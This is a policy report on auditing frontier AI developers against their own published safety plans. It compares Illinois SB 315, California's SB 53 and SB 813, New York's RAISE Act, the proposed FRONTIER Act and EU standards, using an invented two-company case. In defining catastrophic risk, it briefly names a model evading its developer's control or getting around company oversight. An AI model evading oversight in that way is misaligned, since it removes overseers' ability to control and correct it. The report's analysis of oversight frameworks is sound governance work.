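# Auditing frontier AI developers against their own safety plans when no agreed standard exists

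## What a developer's safety plan is and what an audit of it can show

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents setting out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and US statutes use the term "frontier AI framework". This report calls all of them "safety plans", or just "plans". Developers wrote the first plans voluntarily in 2023. Since 2025 lawmakers have been turning them into legal duties, and some laws require or encourage an outside auditor to check whether a developer keeps to its own plan. There is no agreed standard for what a plan must contain or how much risk it may accept, so the auditor may have little to measure a company against except the company's own rules.

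An invented case shows how two developers can treat similar models differently and both pass an audit. Alder and Birch each finish a model, and the two models are about equally good at biology. Both companies worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Alder's plan calls for extra safeguards once a model gives a science graduate noticeably more help than a search engine would. Birch's plan calls for them only once a model can guide a person with no training through the whole job. Both models fall between these two thresholds. Alder's tests put its model over its threshold, so the company holds the release for six weeks while engineers build filters and tighten security. Birch finds its model under its threshold, records the result as its plan requires, and releases the model the next morning. A year later, an auditor visits both companies, reads their test logs and minutes,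 finds that each followed its own plan, and gives them the same clean report.

Neither auditor has made a mistake, but a hospital choosing between the two models would read the same sentence about each developer and might well assume that the models carry similar risk. Birch's plan looks lenient, meaning that a developer can follow it in full and still leave risk above an acceptable level. Birch may also have set its limit about right, with Alder being overcautious. Checking conduct against the plan can't show which is true.

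### What a plan contains

Safety plans apply to frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. Legislators have preferred to define them by quantities that are easier to check, mainly computing power and company revenue.

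METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve plans that companies had published by December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine recurring elements. All twelve plans describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine address when or how often the developer will run evaluations, and eight give conditions for halting development. By METR's count, then, an auditor would find no capability threshold to check in three of the plans.

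Most plans cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026); a minority add matters such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. For each danger, a typical plan commits the developer to certain mitigations if a model reaches a threshold, which is a set level of capability or risk. Evaluations, meaning tests of the model, show whether it has reached that level. Mitigations might include filters on dangerous requests or stronger security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run.

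Real thresholds differ in much the same way as Alder's and Birch's, though less starkly. In the versions METR quotes, a model reaches OpenAI's "high" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help towards a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks at whether a model's help to actors with low to medium resources would add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which seems to let it discount help that people could get elsewhere. The same model could reach one of these thresholds but not another. No one can simply rank them from strict to lax, because they differ in whom the model helps, what the help is compared with, and how bad the outcome has to be.

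Someone also has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and how to interpret the plan where its wording is unclear. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows. The officer also settles questions of interpretation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

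The plan also includes rules for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose amendments, the board approves them in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and one of them revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An auditor reviewing that year would first have to work out which version applied on each day.

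Amending a safety plan can change whether the same conduct counts as a breach. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval in its plan. The new version of the plan extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the delay had produced better tests and that rushed ones would be worse. This is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapse. Still, the same timing would have been well within the new limit, with no change in the models.

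### The three parties, and why criteria come first

An audit involves the developer, the auditor, and the people who rely on the auditor's report. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial accounts, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. The audit is meant to raise the confidence of users other than the developer, which could use its own staff if it only wanted to know whether it had followed its plan.

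The users of a plan audit are unusually varied. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists customers, governments, rival developers and the public, along with people inside the company, since directors and most employees can't see what the safety teams do. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns that when a company puts an assurance report on its website, the report may reach people who don't fully understand its purpose. It advises auditors to take on such work only if they can at least identify a typical user. This is difficult for a plan audit, because a board member who has read the plan and a journalist who hasn't will interpret "compliant" differently.

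Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor measures what it examines, and they have to exist before the work starts. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, explains that an auditor who doesn't yet know the requirements can't know what information to collect. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement is a difference between what someone reports and what a proper measurement against the criteria would give, so a report can't be misstated if there are no criteria. And if the parties chose the criteria after seeing the evidence, they could always choose ones that the evidence meets.

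A company's own plan can serve as criteria in this formal sense. ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, whether general or detailed, and set no condition on who states it or how demanding it is. Accountants also test whether criteria are suitable, including whether they are complete and neutral. A plan audit is unusual because the developer being examined also wrote the criteria. Even Brundage and colleagues, who strongly advocate auditing, call it critical that auditors have a meaningful set of safety and security standards to use.

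### Testing, compliance, adequacy and certification

People use "audit" loosely for several activities, and the conclusions of one can't replace those of another. Brundage and colleagues deliberately use the word for both checking a developer's claims and evaluating its practices against outside standards. Readers of an audit report need to know which of these the auditor did.

*Testing* a model means determining some of its characteristics by a set procedure. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran trials of how much the model helped novices and measured its accuracy on a public biology benchmark. Results like these show what one model did under particular conditions, and they depend a good deal on how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the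 model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. A low score from a weak test may mean very little. Testing the model also doesn't show how the company handles it, including who can copy the weights and whether staff use an unreleased version with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching the public. For Alder and Birch, though, a common test would have shown that the two models were equally capable, which both audits missed.

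A *compliance audit* examines whether the developer did what its plan, or a law, requires. Homewood and colleagues use the term "compliance review" because they had voluntary checks in mind, and note that "audit" is more often used for legal obligations. A clean conclusion means that the developer kept its promises in every respect that matters, over a stated period and on the evidence the auditor saw. Without an audit, outsiders have only the company's word. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit. A clean conclusion can still be wrong if staff withhold information or the auditor is anxious to keep a large client. It is also uninformative about commitments that no conduct could breach, such as the provision in an earlier Anthropic plan that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions.

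Even a correct and well-supported finding that a developer followed its safety plan does not show how much risk remains. Anthropic acknowledges this in its current plan, where it promises a third-party review roughly once a year that will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

An *adequacy assessment* addresses the substantive question of whether the plan, if followed, would keep risk at an acceptable level. Alder and Birch differ on this question. Answering it requires criteria from outside the plan, and few exist. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, for linking capabilities to it, and for choosing the right mitigations.

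Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published plans on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best plan on each criterion would have scored 54%. Every plan scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, which is the part an adequacy assessor needs most. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality, and they caution that a company's practice may not match its documents. Anthropic's 34% therefore isn't a measure of how safe the company is, and different criteria might well reorder the list. Still, the plans seem to leave out much that older high-risk industries write down.

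Anthropic's second kind of outside review comes closer to assessing adequacy. Reviewers read its periodic Risk Reports and comment publicly on the reasoning, including any key claims they disagree with. For now the plan requires this review only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research and its public version has significant redactions. The company also concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A conclusion about adequacy is therefore a reasoned judgement based on a level of acceptable risk that the assessor had to choose, and a reader who rejects that level can reject the conclusion. A favourable review of the written plan also does not show that the company follows it.

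*Certifying* means formally stating that someone has shown the requirements to be met. Standards bodies call it certification when an independent third party issues the statement. The statement puts the issuer's name to a decision but adds no evidence. A certificate that Birch complied with its frontier AI framework would be true, but it would cover only what the framework requires. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, in which a European data-infrastructure project reprints the ISO/IEC definition, includes the note that such an assurance does not, of itself, give any contractual or legal guarantee.

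Certificates also go out of date. NIST, the US standards agency, raises this problem in a slide on conformity assessment: "What about assurances next week?" Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions about AI to become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their models and the software around them. Anyone shown a certificate therefore needs to know what the requirements were and when the developer met them.

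### From voluntary promise to legal duty

METR proposed such plans in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. These commitments were not legally binding. From 2025, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 gave plans a legal role, and New York's RAISE Act does too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the companies' plans as a foundation for all three regimes. California's law requires large frontier developers to write a plan, publish it and comply with it.

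As a result, a developer may now have two documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to address the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with California's definitions in separate compliance documents. An auditor has to establish at the outset which document to audit against. If it is the legal one, the audit will not examine any further promises in the voluntary plan, and a reader who knows only the more famous document could easily assume that a clean report covers them.

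## What current laws ask an auditor to certify

A law that requires an audit also determines, at least in part, which document the auditor works from. Four details matter when reading such a law: who must be audited, what the auditor must conclude, which requirements the auditor checks against, and when the obligation starts. The third is the easiest to get wrong, because it is often spread across several clauses that a summary runs together. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the Illinois audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The enacted text refers to "the requirements of this Section", which means section 10 only. An auditor who relied on the note might spend days checking whistleblower notices that fall outside the audit.

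### Illinois: compliance with section 10

Illinois was the first US state to make AI developers hire independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315, or SB 315) in early July 2026.

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can exceed 10²⁶ operations by fine-tuning an older model.

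The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a plan and an audit begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that qualifies after that date has 90 days before its audit duty starts. Since the plan and audit duties begin together, an auditor hired in January 2028 will have no earlier period in which the Act required the developer to follow a plan. Other duties in section 10, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, have no later start date and so apply from January 2027, which may give the auditor a year of conduct under those duties to examine. The developer has to hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act doesn't fix the period an audit must cover or set a date for the first report. One company's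 first report might cover three months and another's a full year, which would make them hard to compare.

The auditor must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section" and set out any material deviations. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", and it doesn't name an auditing standard. It requires the audit to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a fairly settled meaning for financial accounts but not, so far, for AI safety.

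The auditor's conclusion concerns the developer's compliance with section 10. Section 10(a) obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan. A developer that breaks its plan therefore breaks section 10, so the plan becomes part of the auditor's criteria. Section 25 confirms this reading by listing failure to comply with one's "own frontier AI framework" among the violations that carry a civil penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

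Section 10 also imposes duties that the developer didn't write. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. It must explain its redactions. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

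That last duty could matter even when a company follows its plan. Suppose Birch, the company with the higher threshold in the invented case, tells customers that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons. Its test logs show that the model helps science graduates noticeably, though not enough to reach Birch's threshold. Birch has followed its plan, but its statement may have breached section 10. An auditor who compared Birch's conduct only with its plan would miss this and do less than Illinois requires.

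The required conclusion does not cover duties outside section 10, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (section 15), filing a yearly disclosure statement (section 18) and protecting whistleblowers (section 20). The auditor may still have to test some of these duties if the developer includes them in its plan. For example, a plan has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and if the developer promises there to report them within 72 hours, the auditor has to test that promise.

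The drafting isn't entirely consistent about whether the Illinois audit covers incident reporting. Section 17 would let a developer meet its Illinois duties by complying with an equivalent federal law. To qualify, the federal law must require audits of the developer's risk assessment and of its "critical safety incident reporting", with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Perhaps the drafters assumed that the Illinois audit already covered incident reporting. A careful auditor would probably agree with the developer in advance whether to test it, and tell readers what they decided.

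### What a plan has to describe

Most of the leniency in the law comes from the wording of section 10(a), which requires the developer to *comply with* its framework but requires the framework only to *describe* how the developer "approaches" ten matters. The table lists the five where the difference seems largest.

| What the plan must describe | What section 10(a) does not require |
|---|---|
| Incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Adopting any particular standard |
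| Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Setting a threshold at any particular level |
| Applying mitigations on the basis of the assessments | Mitigations of any particular strength |
| Reviewing the adequacy of mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | A finding of adequacy by anyone but the developer |
| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | A minimum number of outside assessments, or any duty to follow their advice |

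The same verb applies to the other five items: plan updates, security for the weights of unreleased models, incident response, internal governance, and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Alder's and Birch's plans both describe how the company defines its threshold, which is one of the items the Act lists. An auditor in Illinois could find that both plans contain everything on that list and that both companies followed their plans. Section 10(a) would give the auditor no basis for marking Birch down for choosing the higher level.

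The Act seems to require that a developer's protocols and mitigations exist, but it doesn't define how well they must work. It defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an auditor could reasonably refuse to accept a statement of good intentions as a framework. A developer also can't describe its approach to applying mitigations if it has none. Since the duty begins in 2028, no court has yet had occasion to read more into the definition.

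The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the plan must cover. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, largely unsupervised criminal conduct by the model, or the model evading control. A plan can be complete under the Act without mentioning discrimination, smaller-scale fraud or harm to individual users.

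Because developers must comply with everything in the framework, a stricter plan exposes them to more legal risk. If Alder had released its model on the same morning as Birch, without the extra safeguards, it would have broken its own plan and risked a penalty of up to $1 million, while Birch could lawfully do the same thing. The penalty gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the more lenient draft, although $1 million is a small sum for companies with revenue above $500 million, and they have other reasons to keep strict rules, including customers who ask about them.

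### Changing the plan

A duty to follow one's own plan would accomplish little if the developer could rewrite the plan whenever it became inconvenient, and Illinois restricts rewriting only lightly. A large frontier developer must review its plan at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Within 30 days of making a material modification, it must publish the new plan with a justification. No one has to approve the change or find the justification convincing, and the Act doesn't forbid making the plan more lenient.

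The 30 days can make it unclear whether a developer was complying with its plan when it released a model. Suppose Alder's tests put a model over its threshold on a Monday. On Tuesday Alder raises the threshold to Birch's level, on Wednesday it releases the model without extra safeguards, and four weeks later it publishes the new plan and its reasons.

On one reading it did, because a period for publishing changes afterwards seems to assume that they can take effect first. On the other, Alder was still bound by the old threshold, because section 10(a) obliges a developer both to publish its plan and to comply with it, which suggests that the plan it follows should be the one it has published. The text supports either reading. Alder would have further difficulties under section 10, though, because it had to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day of release, and readers could compare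 those with the plan on its website. If the website still showed a threshold that Alder had abandoned, that might itself count as a misleading statement about compliance.

An auditor can't settle the legal question but can report when the developer adopted and published each version, and which version the audit applied to each decision. Developers can also close the gap themselves with a rule that changes must be published by the day they take effect, as Anthropic has done. If the plan under audit contains such a rule, the auditor can hold the developer to it even though the statute allows more time.

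### California and New York

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as modelled substantially on California's SB 53 (formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a plan, and lists matters that the plan must describe. An earlier version of SB 53 included an audit of the developer against its own plan, but legislators dropped that clause before passing the bill.

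California makes it unlawful for a developer to break its plan but doesn't require an auditor to check. The state would have to learn of a breach in some other way, perhaps from an incident report or an employee. New York's law is much the same. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended RAISE Act with SB 53 as laws under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks, and treats independent verification as the new element in Illinois. A developer covered only by the Californian and New York laws can still commission an audit, but the questions the auditor must answer will be set by contract.

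In September 2026 California added two more laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organization (IVO), which the state's Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risk. AB 1405 covers the registration of AI auditors. Neither law mandates audits as Illinois does, and SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

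CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page that collects the bill's successive texts, includes the June 2026 draft, under which a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would have written the criteria. Its seven members would have been two people from AI businesses of different sizes, an academic, representatives of civil society and of workers, an accountant, and the Attorney General or a designee. The commission would have published two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would have tested whether an AI system and the controls around it met state law requirements. An advanced safety standard would have tested whether a system substantially exceeded those requirements and achieved "demonstrable outcomes".

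The commission would also have needed "objective and clearly defined criteria" for several questions that auditors now have to leave open, including whether a developer's measures against foreseeable risks were adequate, and whether the level of risk was appropriate given the system's purpose, its likely misuse and the severity of possible harm. With a good standard, an auditor could have judged Alder and Birch on the same scale. But the draft tied the minimum tier to existing state law, which for frontier developers consists largely of the duty to follow their own plans. An auditor applying the minimum standard might therefore still have been checking developers against their own plans, while the advanced tier would have had to go further.

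The legislature removed the commission and both tiers. Under the enacted text, an applicant for IVO status submits the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must draw up the application requirements and designation criteria by January 1, 2028, taking existing standards and best practices into account. Designation will thus depend partly on whether the agency finds an applicant competent to choose its own measures, and two designated IVOs could use quite different ones.

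The definition of an audit also changed. The June draft defined it as an assessment of an AI system against one of the two standards. Under a later draft, an audit checked whether a system met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements under state law. The final version covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a developer needs to comply with state law. Each revision shifted the focus away from how dangerous the model is and toward how the company runs itself.

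The enacted law allows common standards. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to advise on identifying standards, and it must report their findings to the legislature. The groups' work could lead to something like the lost tiers, but the law doesn't require the agency to produce them.

### The two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

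The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which hasn't become law, would require compliance and adequacy work under separate sections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and records the bill's referral to committee on July 23, 2026.

Section 4(c) would require an audit closely resembling the Illinois one. A large frontier developer would have to hire a third party every year, starting one year after enactment or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The bill would cover a somewhat different group of companies because it defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A young company with $100 million in revenue last year and $3 billion in AI spending over three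 years would fall under section 4(c) but not the Illinois Act. An established firm with $600 million in revenue and modest AI spending could fall under the Illinois Act but not section 4(c).

The auditor's conclusion would also be narrower than in Illinois. The auditor would state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own published framework, not with the rest of section 4. The audit would not cover Birch's misleading statement to customers unless Birch's plan contained a promise about such statements.

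This narrowness weakens section 3 of the bill, which would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, write minimum requirements for safety plans within 180 days. Those rules could, in principle, prevent very lenient plans. But the section 4(c) auditor would compare conduct with the plan and would have no duty to compare the plan with the federal minimum, so someone in government would have to do that. The maximum penalty for failing to follow the plan is $1 million for each day the violation continues, or $30 million for a 30-day breach.

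The U.S. House of Representatives text again mostly requires the plan to describe things. It calls for "information relating to how such developer carries out" nine activities. "Carries out" is perhaps a little firmer than the "approaches" in Illinois, since it implies that the developer does these things. But the list has no separate item on applying mitigations, which appear only within other items.

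The bill handles amendments better than Illinois does in two ways. First, it defines a material modification as a significant change to the framework, including a change in how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would write criteria for recognising one. Second, because section 4(c) refers to the *published* framework, Alder would find it harder to argue that an unpublished amendment excused its Wednesday release. The developer would still have 30 days to publish its justification, which would not need anyone's approval.

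Section 5 would impose a different requirement on a smaller group, the "very large" frontier developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Each would have to retain a federally licensed IVO to assess continually whether its plan, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate, with reports at least every six months. The duty would begin one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. A shortage of qualified assessors could therefore delay it indefinitely.

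Section 5 of the bill outlines a criterion for this, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) identifies as the benchmark for the IVO's work. It depends on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the enacted SB 813, the bill would have licence applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods for applying that criterion to a model.

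The federal check on those proposals would be stronger than California's. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments and would have to revoke a licence if technical change made the IVO's methods obsolete. Even so, Alder and Birch could hire different IVOs, each using an approved method, and get conclusions that a reader couldn't safely compare.

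An IVO that found Birch's plan inadequate would recommend corrections. Birch would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Section 5 sets penalties for failures such as refusing access or not responding, but none for having an inadequate plan. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order Birch to restrict or suspend the model.

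Very large developers would fall under both sections. A company could properly receive a clean compliance report under section 4(c) and an unfavourable assessment under section 5 in the same month. The IVO might also comment on compliance, because the developer's follow-up report to the Under Secretary must include the IVO's determination of whether the company followed its plan. A large developer below the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds would undergo only the compliance audit, even if its model were just as capable.

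### The revised bill and its rivals

Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking. According to their article, the bill includes a regulator within the Commerce Department, a power to block dangerous models, and reliance on IVOs, but no binding federal safety standards. The first three were already in the July text, so the basic design seems to have survived. The revised bill also leaves stronger state laws in place, so a federal audit wouldn't automatically replace the Illinois one. The article does not discuss the wording of the audit clauses, so sections 4(c) and 5 may have changed.

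Two competing proposals would give government more control. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models against government standards. Anthropic, by contrast, circulated a draft bill to lawmakers that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act.

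These proposals differ mainly in who would write the criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for mandatory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They argue that companies have repeatedly broken public trust and can't be left to set their own rules. An audit against the developer's own plan doesn't address that objection, because it checks whether the company followed rules it chose. Section 5 addresses part of the objection by having a licensed assessor choose the rules instead of the developer.

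The argument for letting assessors propose their own methods is that they may be able to update them faster than a regulator can. Hashim and colleagues, who favour the SAFE AI Act, call its timetable its biggest problem because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. But speed helps only if the methods are sound, and the July bill would give the Under Secretary just 180 days to write the rules for judging them.

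Developers may face a deadline sooner than under any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before the Illinois duty begins. They don't specify what the auditors must conclude or what they must audit against. Until that is clear, a developer can't know whether to hire a firm that checks procedures or one that can judge risk.

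The table sets out what each measure would have an outside auditor conclude. The FRONTIER Act entries refer to the July 2026 text.

| Law or bill | Who must undergo the audit | Conclusion required | Measured against | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance | Section 10 of the Act, including the duty to follow one's own plan | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
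| California SB 53 | No one | Neither | Not applicable; the developer must still follow its plan | No audit duty |
| New York RAISE Act | No one | Neither | Not applicable | No audit duty |
| California SB 813 | No one; hiring an IVO is voluntary | Neither | Methods that the IVO proposes when it applies for designation | Agency must set application rules by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No one; the law concerns registration of auditors | Neither | Not applicable | No audit duty |
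| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) (bill) | Large frontier developers | Compliance | The developer's own published plan | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | Very large frontier developers | Adequacy | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", using the IVO's approved methods | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets a licence, or 90 days after qualifying if later |

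## Which published standards an auditor can use, and what they leave open

An auditor who wants something firmer than the developer's own plan will look first for a published standard. The four main sources are the European standards written to support the EU's AI Act, the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. All four contain material an auditor can use, and the EU Code contains a lot of it. But none of them fixes how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so an auditor can't use them to judge whether Alder or Birch chose the right threshold.

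### European standards for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, write AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. These are consensus standards, meaning requirements that are agreed through a recognised body and that anyone can use. According to a Council of the EU document, the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, then adopted a new request in 2025 that moved the deadline to August 2026.

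The requested standards are for high-risk AI systems, which the AI Act defines mostly by use, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. High capability alone doesn't make a general-purpose model a high-risk system, and the Act sets separate duties for the most capable models. The Act does allow for standards on general-purpose models, and lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until one is published, but JTC 21's current work wasn't designed to produce them. The requested standards would matter if Alder sold a hiring tool, but they would be little help in auditing Alder's biological weapons threshold.

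The main standard published so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the AI Act. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does internationally for AI management. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The first number overstates the progress, since three of the five published documents the portal highlights are technical reports rather than standards, and a fourth concerns the competence of AI ethicists.

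The document closest to a plan auditor's concerns is prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft went to national members for comment in May, and the Luxembourg portal still lists it as under development. An auditor could borrow its structure but shouldn't present it as an agreed standard.

A published standard gains its full legal effect only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has a standard cited if it finds that the standard accurately reflects the law. A company that follows the cited standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. When a developer advertises compliance with EN 18286, customers may wrongly assume that this presumption applies, so an auditor should check that the Journal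 cites the standard before repeating the claim.

The committee has also been working under pressure. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explained that delayed standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. The committee would address any comments from that consultation in the next version. This gets standards out sooner, but it leaves known objections unresolved in the first editions.

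Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, largely because the standards weren't ready. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which set out what had become enforceable on August 2, covered general-purpose models, transparency rules and banned practices but did not mention the high-risk requirements. The duties on frontier developers went ahead on schedule, so an auditor of a safety plan has little reason to wait for JTC 21's standards.

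The auditor can take questions about control from EN 18286, such as who at Birch approved the threshold, whether a record of the decision exists, and whether staff worked from the current version of the plan. A quality management system can make a company very consistent at applying a threshold without improving the threshold itself.

### The EU Code of Practice: who decides what is acceptable

The EU Code is far more useful to an auditor. Independent experts drafted it to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a safety plan.

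Under Measure 4.1 of Commitment 4, the developer must describe and justify how it will decide whether the risks from a model are acceptable. For each risk it defines "appropriate systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It then explains how it will use the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable. The criteria are the developer's own, since the glossary defines them as criteria in the framework "that Signatories use to decide" whether risks are acceptable, and the signatories are the developers.

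Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding the model or adding mitigations, and then repeat the assessment. This is a real commitment to stop, but it depends on the developer's own finding under its own criteria.

The Code still constrains that finding much more than Illinois law does. Illinois only requires Birch to describe its approach to thresholds, while the Code would require it to justify in writing why its higher threshold keeps risk acceptable. Birch would also need a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities and safeguards that people get around. Its report on the model would have to state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An auditor who found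 no justification, or no margin, could report a clear departure from the Code without taking a view on the right threshold.

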